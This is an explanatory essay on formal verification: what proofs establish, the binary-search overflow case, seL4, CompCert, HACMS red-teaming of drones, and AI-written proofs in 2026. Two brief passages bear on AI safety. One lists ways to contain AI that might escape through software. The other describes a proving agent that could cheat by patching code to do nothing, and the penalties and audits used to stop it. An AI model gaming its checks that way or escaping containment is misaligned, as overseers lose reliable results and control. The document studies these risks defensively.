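# What formal methods and verified software can contribute to managing very capable AI

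## What does a formal proof about software establish?

Formal methods are techniques for describing computer systems in mathematical language and proving facts about them. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) traces the practice back to paper proofs about simple programs, beginning with one by Alan Turing in 1949; software for checking such proofs followed in the 1970s. Industry took an interest where mistakes were most expensive. In 1994 Intel had to take back millions of Pentium chips that divided some numbers wrongly, at a cost of $475 million. *Computational Logic* (Paulson, 2017) lists this case among the failures that motivate the field. Most ordinary software has gone without proofs because writing them takes PhD-level training and a great deal of labour, as *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains. AI has revived the subject because AI systems now find flaws in software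 cheaply and can write many of the proofs.

### The basic terms

A formal specification is a mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do. For a sorting program, it might require the output to contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. A program has functional correctness if it does exactly what its specification requires for every allowed input. Many specifications cover only a single property, for example that a program never writes outside its own memory.

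The system model describes mathematically what each instruction does to the program's variables, how memory behaves, and what the hardware may do. If security matters, the model must also include an attacker with defined powers. Formal verification means proving that this model meets the specification in every case the model allows. The proof starts from axioms and definitions, and each step follows a fixed rule of logic.

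Such chains are extremely long when written out in full, so people build them in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle that fills in routine steps and checks the result mechanically. Only a small core of the proof assistant, the proof checker, accepts or rejects a finished proof. Ringer and colleagues report that one research team, testing how small a useful checker could be, got it below 2,700 lines of code. The checker applies the same rules whether a professor, a search program or a language model wrote the proof.

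A proof's trusted base is everything that has to be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean: the specification, the system model, the axioms, the proof checker and the hardware it runs on. Much else can stay outside it. For example, *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020) used a large computer search to settle how few compare-and-swap steps suffice to sort 11 or 12 items. Nobody needs to trust the search program, because it produced a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check, and a separate program checked the certificate. The checking program has a machine-checked proof of correctness in the proof assistant Isabelle, so readers mainly need to trust the statement of the result and Isabelle's proof checker.

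A test, by contrast, runs the real program on one input and shows what happened that time. Fuzz testing, which runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs to find crashes, extends this to millions of cases. But Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, point out that any assurance it gives assumes the program in use will never reach a state it did not reach during the tests. That assumption is almost certainly false for any substantial program. A proof covers all the inputs at once, but only in the model.

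### A worked example: the midpoint of a binary search

Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the target, and repeating. Let lo and hi be the positions of the first and last entries still under consideration. The program computes

mid = (lo + hi) / 2, rounded down.

The search works only if mid lies between lo and hi, and proving that it does takes a few lines. Assume lo ≤ hi. Adding lo to both sides gives 2·lo ≤ lo + hi, and adding hi to both sides gives lo + hi ≤ 2·hi. Halving both results gives lo ≤ (lo + hi)/2 ≤ hi. Rounding down cannot take the result below lo, because lo is a whole number. The argument holds for all of the infinitely many pairs of whole numbers with lo ≤ hi.

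Programs often store whole numbers as 32-bit signed integers, whose largest possible value is 2,147,483,647. If lo = 1,500,000,000 and hi = 2,000,000,000, both fit, but their sum, 3.5 billion, does not. In the programming language Java, the sum wraps round by 2³² to −794,967,296. Half of that is −397,483,648, which is not a valid position in any list, so the program stops with an error. In C, the consequences are unpredictable.

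Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, describes this fault in a binary search from Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls*. Bentley had proved the search correct and then tested it, but the fault went unnoticed for two decades. Bloch had written the same line into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years until it broke someone's program. The fault appears only with lists of roughly a billion entries or more, which were inconceivable in the 1980s but common at Google by 2006.

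One repair is to compute lo + (hi − lo)/2. When lo is not negative, neither hi − lo nor the final result is larger than hi, so nothing overflows. In the example, the result is 1,750,000,000. Bloch's first suggested repair for C relied on the result of an overflowing signed addition, which a reader noticed in 2008 that the C standard leaves undefined.

Bentley's proof was valid, and his theorem is true of whole numbers, but whole numbers were the wrong model for the program's integers. The same kind of reasoning catches the mistake when the model is better, as an example in the documentation for SBV shows. SBV is a library for the programming language Haskell that passes questions about programs to an automated solver. The example models the variables as 32-bit integers. For the original formula, the solver finds that when lo and hi are both 2,147,483,647, the computed "midpoint" is −1. For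 the corrected formula, it finds no overflow and proves that the value is right. Testing all of the roughly 2.3 billion billion pairs of 32-bit values with 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi would take about 73 years at a billion pairs a second.

### Three gaps between a proof and a safe system

The midpoint error arose because the model did not match the real machine. A proof can also fail its users if the specification does not capture what they wanted or the check of the proof was unsound.

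A program can meet its specification without doing what the specification's writer intended. If the specification of a sorting program requires ascending order but not that the output contain the same items as the input, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. *Trusting Computations* (2012) gives a similar example, a random-number function that can satisfy its specification while returning the same number every time. The team behind seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof of functional correctness, warns on seL4's website that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Deciding what to state involves choices. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) give the example of a queue that several processes share. Before anything can be proved about the queue, somebody must decide whether the property of interest is memory safety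 or the order in which items come out, whether a request for memory can fail, and which operations count as indivisible.

An extreme case is the vacuous proof, which is valid but establishes nothing useful. If a midpoint theorem assumed both lo < hi and hi < lo, one could prove any conclusion, because no numbers satisfy both assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus show that AI systems that write specifications also make this mistake. No proof assistant can close the gap between a specification and what people intended, because the intention is not mathematics. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025), which considers software that makes legal decisions, attributes this gap to the uncertainty that always arises when somebody turns an intention into language. The resulting formal statements are also hard to understand. Murray and van Oorschot mention that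 Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to lecture on it.

Every model leaves things out, so there is a gap between the model and the real system. Paulson compares this with school physics problems about frictionless surfaces. A verifier may treat finite-precision arithmetic as exact or encryption as unbreakable, and either simplification can be sensible if the danger comes from something else. It becomes a problem when the omitted detail matters. For example, most models of memory assume that a cell changes only when a program writes to it. Row-hammer attacks break that assumption by accessing some memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring ones. Murray and van Oorschot observe that such an attack on a verified system does not refute the proof, which was about the model, though it matters to anyone relying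 on the system.

Overflow still causes such trouble. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 attack on a compression program written and verified in Lean. The attack exposed a fault in the runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. The proofs had assumed that this code was correct. To reserve space for an array, the runtime added 24 to the size requested. For a size near the 64-bit limit, the sum wrapped round to a small number, so the program reserved about 23 bytes and then read far more data into them.

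The proof is still useful because it removes the need to worry about the modelled code and leaves a shorter list of assumptions that people can examine or test. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions for seL4, including that the hardware, a few hundred lines of assembly code and the start-up code all work correctly, along with a handful of others.

The last gap is between having a proof and being able to trust the check of it. Proof checkers are programs and have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar produced a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers that is nearly a century old. Both Lean and nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted it, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a bug in Lean's proof checker made it possible to "prove" any statement,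 and Kumar had combined it with an unrelated bug in nanoda. Developers have fixed both bugs.

A check can also mislead when the proof checker works as designed. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits got Lean to display its marks of approval beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The flaw was in a function for cutting up strings of text, outside the proof checker. An extra axiom in the proof was the sign of a problem. It added Lean's compiler to the software that had to be trusted. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends listing the axioms behind any theorem for this reason. Three are standard, and any other needs an explanation.

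The seL4 team thinks the assumptions about hardware and low-level code are "much more likely to cause problems" than the checking of the proof. That seems right for proofs by honest authors, who would run into a checker bug only by accident. It is less reassuring when the author might look for such a bug, and Lean's manual places unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones.

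### The main methods, and what people propose to do with them

In interactive proof, a person or an AI supplies the argument and a proof assistant checks it. This is slow, but it can handle specifications hundreds of pages long. Automated solvers take a property written as a logical formula and search automatically for values that violate it. They need a more restricted language, because no procedure can decide every statement about whole-number arithmetic. Model checking is also automatic and explores every state that a finite model can reach. *Secure System Virtualization* (2020) identifies its main limit as "state space explosion", in which the number of states can multiply with each added component.

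Researchers have proposed several uses of these methods for very capable AI:

- Engineers could harden the software that AI might attack or escape through, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends for the infrastructure around AI agents.
- People could accept an AI's work, such as a program, only when it arrives with a proof that a checker accepts, which Kleppmann would prefer to having humans review the code.
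- A verified layer of ordinary software could check an agent's actions before they take effect, the approach of *Containment Verification* (2026).
- A proof could bound the harm that an AI system does in the world, for instance through the upper limits on the probability of a harmful outcome that Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, describes.
- Verifiers could prove properties of a neural network itself for every input in some range, using the kinds of tools that *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) surveys.
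- Rival companies or states could use proofs to show that they are keeping an agreement about AI without revealing their secrets.
- An AI system that designs its own successor could have to prove that the successor keeps certain safety properties.

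## How well has formally verified software held up in use?

Before AI systems could write proofs, specialists verified a small number of substantial programs by hand, and some of these have been in use for more than a decade. Their record is the baseline for judging the AI-written proofs that came later. Testers and attackers have found very few faults in the verified code, but many in the specifications, assumptions and unverified code around it.

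### seL4, an operating-system kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with unlimited access to the hardware, so a single fault in it can undermine every program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning its designers moved as much as they could, including device drivers, out of the kernel and into ordinary programs. About 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly remain. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe in *seL4* how they proved the C code correct.

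The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract is the specification, which describes what the kernel does when a program makes a request, but not how. A more detailed version, generated from a prototype in the programming language Haskell, adds the data structures and algorithms. The third is the C code. The team proved in Isabelle that the detailed version does only what the specification allows and that the C code does only what the detailed version allows, so the C code also does only what the specification allows. The proof places no limits on what programs running on the kernel may try, so it covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. As long as the assumptions hold, no program can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or subvert it with a malformed request.

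Much of the labour went into more than 150 invariants, facts about the kernel's data that every operation has to preserve. For example, each reference in use must point to an object of the right type. A new feature must preserve all the old invariants and may need new ones, so the work a change requires varies greatly. One new kernel request, which combined several existing ones, took a day to design and write and less than a week to re-verify. Interrupts and a new memory system took several months to build, then one and a half to two person-years to re-verify.

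Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before the main verification work began. Verification found another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or forgotten updates, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

According to seL4's website, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the team completed the proof in 2009. Developers have since found defects in the start-up code, in assumptions about the hardware and the compiler, and in unverified configurations, such as those that use several processor cores. This is the project's own account, but the code is public and outsiders have had more than 15 years to contradict it.

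The team has also extended the proofs. *The seL4 verification project*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, lists a proof that the compiled code matches the C source on two families of processor, so the compiler does not have to be trusted there. Further proofs show that, in suitable configurations, the kernel stops programs from changing or reading one another's data without permission. According to seL4's list of assumptions, the confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, through which a program infers a secret from how long something takes. A device that writes directly to memory could also overwrite the kernel, so its driver needs verification too. Heiser (2026) notes that the proofs still apply only to a single processor core, although work on a multicore version is under way.

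### CompCert, a compiler

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, and a mistake in the translation can make a program misbehave even if its source code has been proved correct. Xavier Leroy wrote the C compiler CompCert and proved in Rocq that the assembly code it produces behaves as the source program does. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, put the compiler and its proof at 42,000 lines and three person-years, against 13 person-years for seL4. They suggest that CompCert was easier because a compiler's correctness can be stated far more briefly than a kernel's. A compiler also works in separate passes that can each be proved correct on their own, while the parts of a kernel depend heavily on one another. CompCert's output ran about 12% slower than that of the standard compiler GCC at a common optimisation setting.

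*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports tests of CompCert alongside ten unverified compilers. The researchers' tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs, so any disagreement meant that at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested both crashed on valid programs and silently mistranslated some.

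CompCert's first six mistranslations came from its front end, the part that reads the source code. The proof did not fully cover the front end at the time. In one case, the compiled program treated −1 as greater than a value that could only be 0 or 1. Two more bugs came from the system model, which omitted a limit on how large a number can fit inside one PowerPC instruction. As a result, CompCert generated instructions that the processor could not represent. The assembler, the next program in the chain, caught them.

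Six years of processor time found no bugs in the middle of the compiler, where optimisation happens and where every other compiler tested had bugs. Leroy then extended the proof to more of the front end, and the testers could no longer find any mistranslation in the development version. This is unusually good evidence because outsiders applied the same test to verified and unverified compilers. It is limited, though, because Csmith's test programs left out floating-point numbers, strings and several other features of C. In a reply to *Trust, But Verify*, a blog post by Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, CompCert's developer said that later tests had also found cases where the compiler stopped with an internal error. When that happens, the compiler produces no program at all rather than an incorrect one.

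### HACMS: attacks on a quadcopter and a helicopter

The existence of seL4 and CompCert helped persuade DARPA, the US military's research agency, to fund the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) from 2012. Its engineers set out to protect whole vehicles from hackers. These included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry two pilots.

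A red team of professional penetration testers attacked the vehicles at the start of the programme and again after each of its three phases. Fisher and colleagues report that the attackers had six weeks for each round and could use the source code and design documents, but had to work remotely. In the first round they succeeded against every vehicle. While the quadcopter was flying, they made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. DARPA's *HACMS* reports that they also reached the flight-control computer on Little Bird, a helicopter that Boeing's engineers had been confident was immune.

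The engineers then rebuilt the software. Their method, described in Cofer (2018), had four parts: a model of the vehicle's architecture with proofs of its main security properties, components generated from languages that rule out certain errors, a verified microkernel (seL4) to keep components apart, and automatic assembly of the final system from the model. seL4 was proved functionally correct, and so, later, was the geofence, which keeps an aircraft inside a permitted area. The main guarantees for the roughly 80,000 lines of new quadcopter code were narrower. The software could not misuse memory, it would discard malformed or unauthenticated messages, and any valid message that arrived would eventually reach the motor controller.

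After the first phase, the red team spent six weeks attacking the quadcopter and could not break in. In the second phase, the defenders put an unverified Linux system, which ran the camera software, in its own compartment on top of seL4 and gave the attackers full administrator rights inside that compartment. The attackers wrecked the camera software, even while the quadcopter was flying, but could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight. Later the team attacked Little Bird in the air with two pilots on board. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) describes attacks through rogue camera software and through an infected USB stick plugged in during maintenance. These attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight.

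DARPA maintains that nobody has yet hacked the system. The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), credits the engineers with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack" but also lists remaining weaknesses. One aircraft violated its geofence because the specification did not match what people wanted. Attackers could make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its software relied on a poor model of how quickly it could slow down. Radio communications stayed vulnerable because the programme had ruled many aspects of them out of scope. Some non-experts misused the tools and believed they had guarantees that they lacked.

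Both accounts can be true if "hacked" means breaking through the verified separation between components. Draper's is more useful to anyone deciding whether to trust the vehicle, because a bad braking model can cause a crash even if that separation holds.

### Where the bugs were in verified distributed systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three formally verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each system, several servers keep copies of the same data and follow a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent. Such protocols are hard to implement correctly. The researchers found 16 bugs in more than eight months of reading code and running tests.

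| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | Verdi erased its old saved data before safely writing the new copy, so a crash in between lost both |
| Verification tools | 3 | A signal from the operating system could make IronFleet's tool accept an incorrect program |
| Specifications and properties to check | 2 | A check in a Chapar example tested a condition that was always true |
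| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

The other specification bug concerned duplicate requests. IronFleet's code avoided carrying out the same request twice, but its specification did not require this. The researchers changed seven lines to switch the protection off, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not regard the protection as part of the property they were proving. The omission could still matter to users, because without the protection a payment could go through twice.

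One of the interface bugs involved code generated from a verified source. When a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server ran out of stack memory while listing the missed requests, and crashed. The proof had assumed unlimited memory, much as Bentley's proof had assumed unlimited integers.

The researchers searched specifically for protocol bugs and found none, whereas mature unverified systems had many. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its interface code. Three prototypes are a small sample. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing-list discussion of the study, Jones (2017) objects that the fair comparison is with systems checked by other techniques on the same budget. That is a good objection to any claim that proof is the best use of money, but it does not affect the finding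 about where the bugs were.

The interface code and specifications that caused most of the bugs were typically only a few hundred lines long. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for these parts and the verification tools, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Proof had made testing more efficient by narrowing down where to look.

### Why so little software had a proof

The seL4 team spent 2.2 person-years designing and writing the kernel and about 20 proving it correct, including nine on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The proof came to 200,000 lines of Isabelle. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel of this kind to take eight person-years including the proof, about twice their estimate for building one conventionally. microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post on the blog of seL4's co-designer Gernot Heiser,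 puts the cost at under $400 per line excluding the tools, only two to three times that of a comparable unverified kernel.

The team also argued that seL4 compared well with conventional security certification, but its figures for the cost of certification are rough. The 2009 paper uses a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line, while Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* uses $1,000 for the same level of certification. Both are higher than seL4's $400, though the certified products would not all have been kernels written by experts in a research laboratory.

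This much work was practical for a few thousand lines that many other programs depend on, but not for most software. At seL4's rate of 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, excluding the tools, a program of a million lines would need more than 1,200 person-years, and perhaps many more if its parts depended on one another as closely as a kernel's do. There were also few people to do the work. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 formal methods experts worldwide. Companies had little reason to train more, since proofs delayed products and the law rarely made software makers pay for the damage their bugs caused.

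Methods that took less effort did spread, but they proved less about the software. Facebook's analysis tool Infer could analyze a programmer's change to a code base of millions of lines in under ten minutes. It checked for only two kinds of error, the use of null references and the failure to release resources.

Fisher and colleagues advised engineers to verify only the parts on which a system's security depends, and to write the proof alongside the code rather than afterwards. They also recommended testing first, because trying to prove a program correct is pointless while it still has obvious bugs. That advice is hard to reconcile with the claim, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*, that formal methods "eliminate the need for debugging". The article reports a 2025 plan to try DARPA's tools on the MQ-9 Reaper drone, 13 years after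 HACMS began. By then AI had started to reduce the effort of writing proofs.

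## Has AI made verification cheap enough for ordinary software?

In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream of software engineering. He argued that a proof is worth paying for only if it costs less than the bugs it prevents, and that for most software it had cost far more. Language models could change this because they were becoming good at writing proofs, and because their mistakes in proofs do little harm, since the proof checker rejects any false step and the model has to try again.

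Kleppmann expected demand to grow as well, since people would want some assurance about AI-written code. In 2025 a specialist still had to guide the work. Kleppmann thought that full automation might be a few years away and that the difficulty would then shift to writing specifications and persuading engineers that the methods had become practical.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, thinks the prediction has come true, citing the many new verification companies and the developers of leading AI coding tools who now discuss verification. But Keles also admits to feeling little confidence when told that a system has been verified, because verified systems still have bugs.

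The projects of autumn 2026 show that writing proofs has become much cheaper. Verifying ordinary software is not yet cheap, because someone still has to work out what to prove, and the programs verified so far have been small.

### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

The largest of these projects is a collaboration between Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

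Libraries like these do not come with formal specifications, and writing one for each would have taken a great deal of expert time. Many do have fuzz tests, maintained for Google's OSS-Fuzz project. Each test uses a harness, a short program that passes a block of bytes to the library, for example as a file to read. Anthropic and Theorem set out to prove that no block could crash the harness, rather than running it on a great many blocks as fuzzing does.

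Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the method works:

1. A compiler turns the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design. It also inserts checks that stop the program if it touches memory it should not or does something the C language leaves undefined. Without the checks, such errors could pass unnoticed.
2. Software combines the machine code with a mathematical model of the processor and of how Linux runs a program, and generates the theorem. Nobody writes any part of it by hand.
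3. A Claude agent writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's proof checker accepts or rejects it.
4. If the agent runs into a real bug, the theorem is false and no proof exists. The agent then patches the library, the software generates a new theorem for the patched program, and the agent tries to prove that one.

The agent could cheat at the last step, because the easiest way to stop a program from crashing is to make it do nothing. The team therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every change.

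The finished theorem covers every input smaller than 64 MB. For each one, the program ends normally, without misusing memory or failing any of its own internal checks, whatever the modelled operating system returns and however it lays out the program's memory. The 64 MB limit is a setting that the team could raise by regenerating the theorem and repeating the proof.

Some harnesses test for more than crashes. A harness for a compression library may compress the input, decompress the result and stop with an error if the two differ. Proving that this harness never stops with an error also proves that the library returns the original data.

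### What the proofs cover

Claude completed proofs for 239 harnesses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of Rocq, with around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Keles puts it at a billion, which is hard to reconcile with the size of a typical proof, since 239 proofs of 600,000 lines come to about 143 million. Even 180 million lines is 900 times the length of seL4's original proof.

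People can rely on these proofs without reading them, but they have to trust the harness, the theorem statement, the models of RISC-V and Linux, Rocq's proof checker, and the computer it runs on.

The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs in software that OSS-Fuzz was already testing. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzz testers are unlikely to try. OpenNET mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, and logic errors. For users of these libraries, the repairs may matter more for now than the theorems, because every build from the corrected source includes them.

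The theorems carry over less well to ordinary use. They cover single-threaded RISC-V programs, which run only one sequence of instructions at a time. Most people run these libraries on other processors, with a different version of the standard C library, and without the extra checks the compiler inserted. A proof about the RISC-V program is good evidence about the source code, but anyone who relies on it for a program on a laptop is again trusting a compiler.

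The harnesses are a more serious limit. Their authors wrote them to feed bytes into a library quickly, and a typical one makes a fixed series of calls. Lim and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented library that reads data in pieces. A client opens a stream, calls a read function any number of times, and closes the stream. The read function should copy no more bytes than remain, but it mistakenly limits the copy to the length of the whole stream.

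Suppose the stream is 64 bytes long and a client asks for 40 bytes twice. The first read is fine. The second starts at byte 40, where only 24 bytes remain, but 40 is less than 64, so the function copies all 40 bytes and runs 16 bytes past the end. The harness in the example opens the stream, reads once and closes it. It never crashes, so the proof succeeds even though the library still has a bug that any normal client could trigger.

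Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs are public and found that, on average, the harness calls only 22.1% of the functions a library offers other programs. For cJSON, a widely used library for reading and writing JSON data, it calls 6.5%. This measure overstates the gap somewhat, because a single call to a function that parses a file can run much of the library's internal code. It also misses part of the gap, because a harness that calls every function may still call them in only one order.

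The proposed remedy is a more general harness, which treats its input as a list of instructions such as "open", "read 40 bytes" and "close". It tracks whether a stream is open and skips any instruction that the library's rules forbid, such as reading from a closed stream. Every legal way of using the library then corresponds to some input, so one theorem covers them all. AI agents wrote such harnesses for the 29 libraries and reached 89.3% of the functions on average. Ordinary testing with these harnesses found new bugs.

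Lim and colleagues have released these harnesses as open challenges, and the proofs will be harder. The prover can follow the program from start to finish when a harness makes a fixed series of calls, but it has to find invariants when the harness allows a series of any length. Invariants like these took up much of the labour on seL4. In the invented library, the invariant is that the current position never passes the end of the stream. For a real library, the invariant would have to describe every data structure that survives from one call to the next.

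### AlphaProof Code and Signal

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a project that proved fewer theorems but tackled a more demanding subject, the encryption in the messaging app Signal. This encryption is meant to ensure that only the sender and recipient can read a message. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, report that a team of AI agents called AlphaProof Code verified Signal's core cryptographic protections in Lean, down to the machine instructions. A programming error can defeat a cryptographic protocol even when its design is sound, so a proof about the design alone would have left out a large part of the risk.

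People decided what to prove, and the agents wrote the proofs. The work took four weeks, according to Schock's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). DeepMind says comparable tasks used to take teams of experts years. Its announcement reports more than three million lines of proof, but EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports about 6.5 million for the study.

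The proofs cover selected security guarantees of a small program built around the code for one-to-one sessions and messages in Signal's library, libsignal. They do not cover the rest of the library. According to Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026), Signal's staff commented on the method, and DeepMind has published the proof files, so anyone can inspect the results.

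DeepMind also tested whether its theorems were strong enough to be useful. The team took two bugs that Signal's developers had fixed and put them back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was unsafe. Such a proof is better evidence than a failure to prove the code safe, which could mean only that the agents gave up too early. It also shows that the specification was strong enough to exclude the faulty versions. However, the test covered only two bugs, and both were already known.

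Schock reports that people had to review only about 1% of the code. If this refers to the Lean code, 1% is between 30,000 and 65,000 lines, depending on which total is right. That is several times the length of seL4's C code. DeepMind could manage that much review, but it is a lot to ask of the volunteers who maintain a typical open-source library.

### Why the proofs moved to machine code

Specialists who wrote proofs by hand usually reasoned about source code, which is shorter and easier to follow than machine code. But the projects of autumn 2026 mostly worked on the compiled program. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives the main reasons. A proof about the compiled program holds even if the compiler has bugs. One model of a processor covers software in every programming language, including parts written directly in machine code.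 That model is also simpler than a model of a full programming language, so there is less to trust.

The drawback is a much longer and more tedious proof. That made the approach impractical when people wrote the proofs, but it matters less now that software writes them and nobody has to read them.

Leip's own project, by the security company Zellic and its partner V12, extends the approach to x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. x86 is much harder to model than RISC-V, and the programs are harder too. The standard C library on most Linux systems, glibc, contains hand-optimised code for particular processors. The version of its text-comparison function that Zellic had to analyse has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The same function in the simpler C library that Anthropic and Theorem used has 14 instructions and four jumps. A plain C program on x86 also executes about ten times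 as many distinct instructions before its own code begins.

Zellic began in mid-September 2026 and published its first results on 30 October. One proof covers an x86 program from when Linux starts it to when it exits, and Leip believes nobody had published such a proof before. It shows that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in the specified way. It assumes one particular model of processor and that Linux never refuses the program's requests for memory, and it allows the program to crash while glibc is still starting up. The result shows that such proofs are possible on the machines people use, but the programs Zellic has covered so far are far simpler than most software that runs on them.

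Some researchers still favor verifying source code. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) presents a method for programs in Rust, a language whose rules already exclude most memory errors, so the proofs don't have to rule them out. A tool translates the source code into Lean, and AI agents write proofs about the Lean version. The aim is to verify code as programmers write it and to keep the proofs up to date as the code changes. Lim and colleagues suspect that proofs about machine code will also need some help from the source code, because compilation removes most of the structure that makes a program understandable.

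### How much effort AI saves

The closest comparison with the older work is an operating-system kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel used to teach operating systems, in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6*. Zeldovich also contributed to the Anthropic study. At 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, xv6 is somewhat smaller than seL4, and its developers did not design it for verification.

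The proof took 102 days, including building the framework for it. If both authors had worked on nothing else, that would be about seven person-months, compared with 20 person-years for seL4. The proof is 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or about 240 lines for each line of the kernel, while seL4's proof had 23.

The two kernels' proofs cover different things, so the comparison is only rough. Under one of the xv6 theorems, if somebody types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only those words or one of a few listed error messages. This requires the kernel, the file system and the program that reads commands to work on several processor cores at once, even if the power fails and comes back. But a system that printed nothing would also satisfy the theorem, so its developers had to run xv6 to confirm that it prints something. The xv6 team has not proved that programs cannot spy on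 one another's data, which the seL4 team has proved for its kernel in suitable configurations.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich are also experts in the field. They laid out the plan in detail and helped design the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. The agents did most of the proof work, but the project still needed people who knew what a good proof of a kernel looks like.

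The use of these tools that takes the least work stops short of full verification. Tolmach and Klaus report in *The proof is in the spec* that Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, asked an AI model to describe one of the company's software packages in a formal language. A couple of short prompts produced 16 proposed bug fixes, some for errors in the timing of simultaneous operations. Ordinary developers can do this today, but it does not show that the remaining code is correct.

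### What is still expensive

Verification has spread fastest where nobody has to write a new specification. Anthropic and Theorem took their specifications from existing tests. Something similar happened in a contest to verify Rust's standard library, which nearly every Rust program uses. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that growth in hand-written specifications levelled off around October 2025, when they covered only a small fraction of the library. A team at Amazon then built a tool that uses an automated solver to check, for each function in the library, whether any input could cause an error. The Rust Foundation describes the result as "an order of magnitude jump".

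Such methods prove generic properties, chiefly that a program does not crash or misuse memory. These proofs are valuable because attackers exploit such errors. But a payroll program can run without crashing and still pay everyone the wrong amount. To rule that out, someone has to specify the right amount, and someone has to review that specification. Lim and colleagues left the encryption libraries OpenSSL and Mbed TLS out of their study because each offers more than 2,000 functions, and a harness for all of them would be too long to review properly.

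Reuse is another unsolved problem. Each program that Anthropic and Theorem verified includes its own copy of the standard C library code it needs. Lim and colleagues list sharing proofs between programs among the things that have to improve, along with the cost of the AI's work. The xv6 project shows how programs could share a proof. Its proof of the kernel applies to any program that runs on that kernel, so verifying a new program takes only a proof about that program.

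Software also changes constantly. A theorem about a compiled program concerns one particular sequence of bytes, so recompiling the same source code with a newer compiler can produce a program that the theorem doesn't cover. Keeping seL4's proofs up to date sometimes took years of specialist labour. AI should greatly reduce this work, because an agent can try to repair a proof as soon as somebody changes the code. Encouragingly, Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved their whole development from Rocq to Lean soon after finishing it. But they made a single large revision to their own work, which is different from keeping proofs current through years of changes by many developers, and the projects of autumn 2026 are too recent to have been through that.

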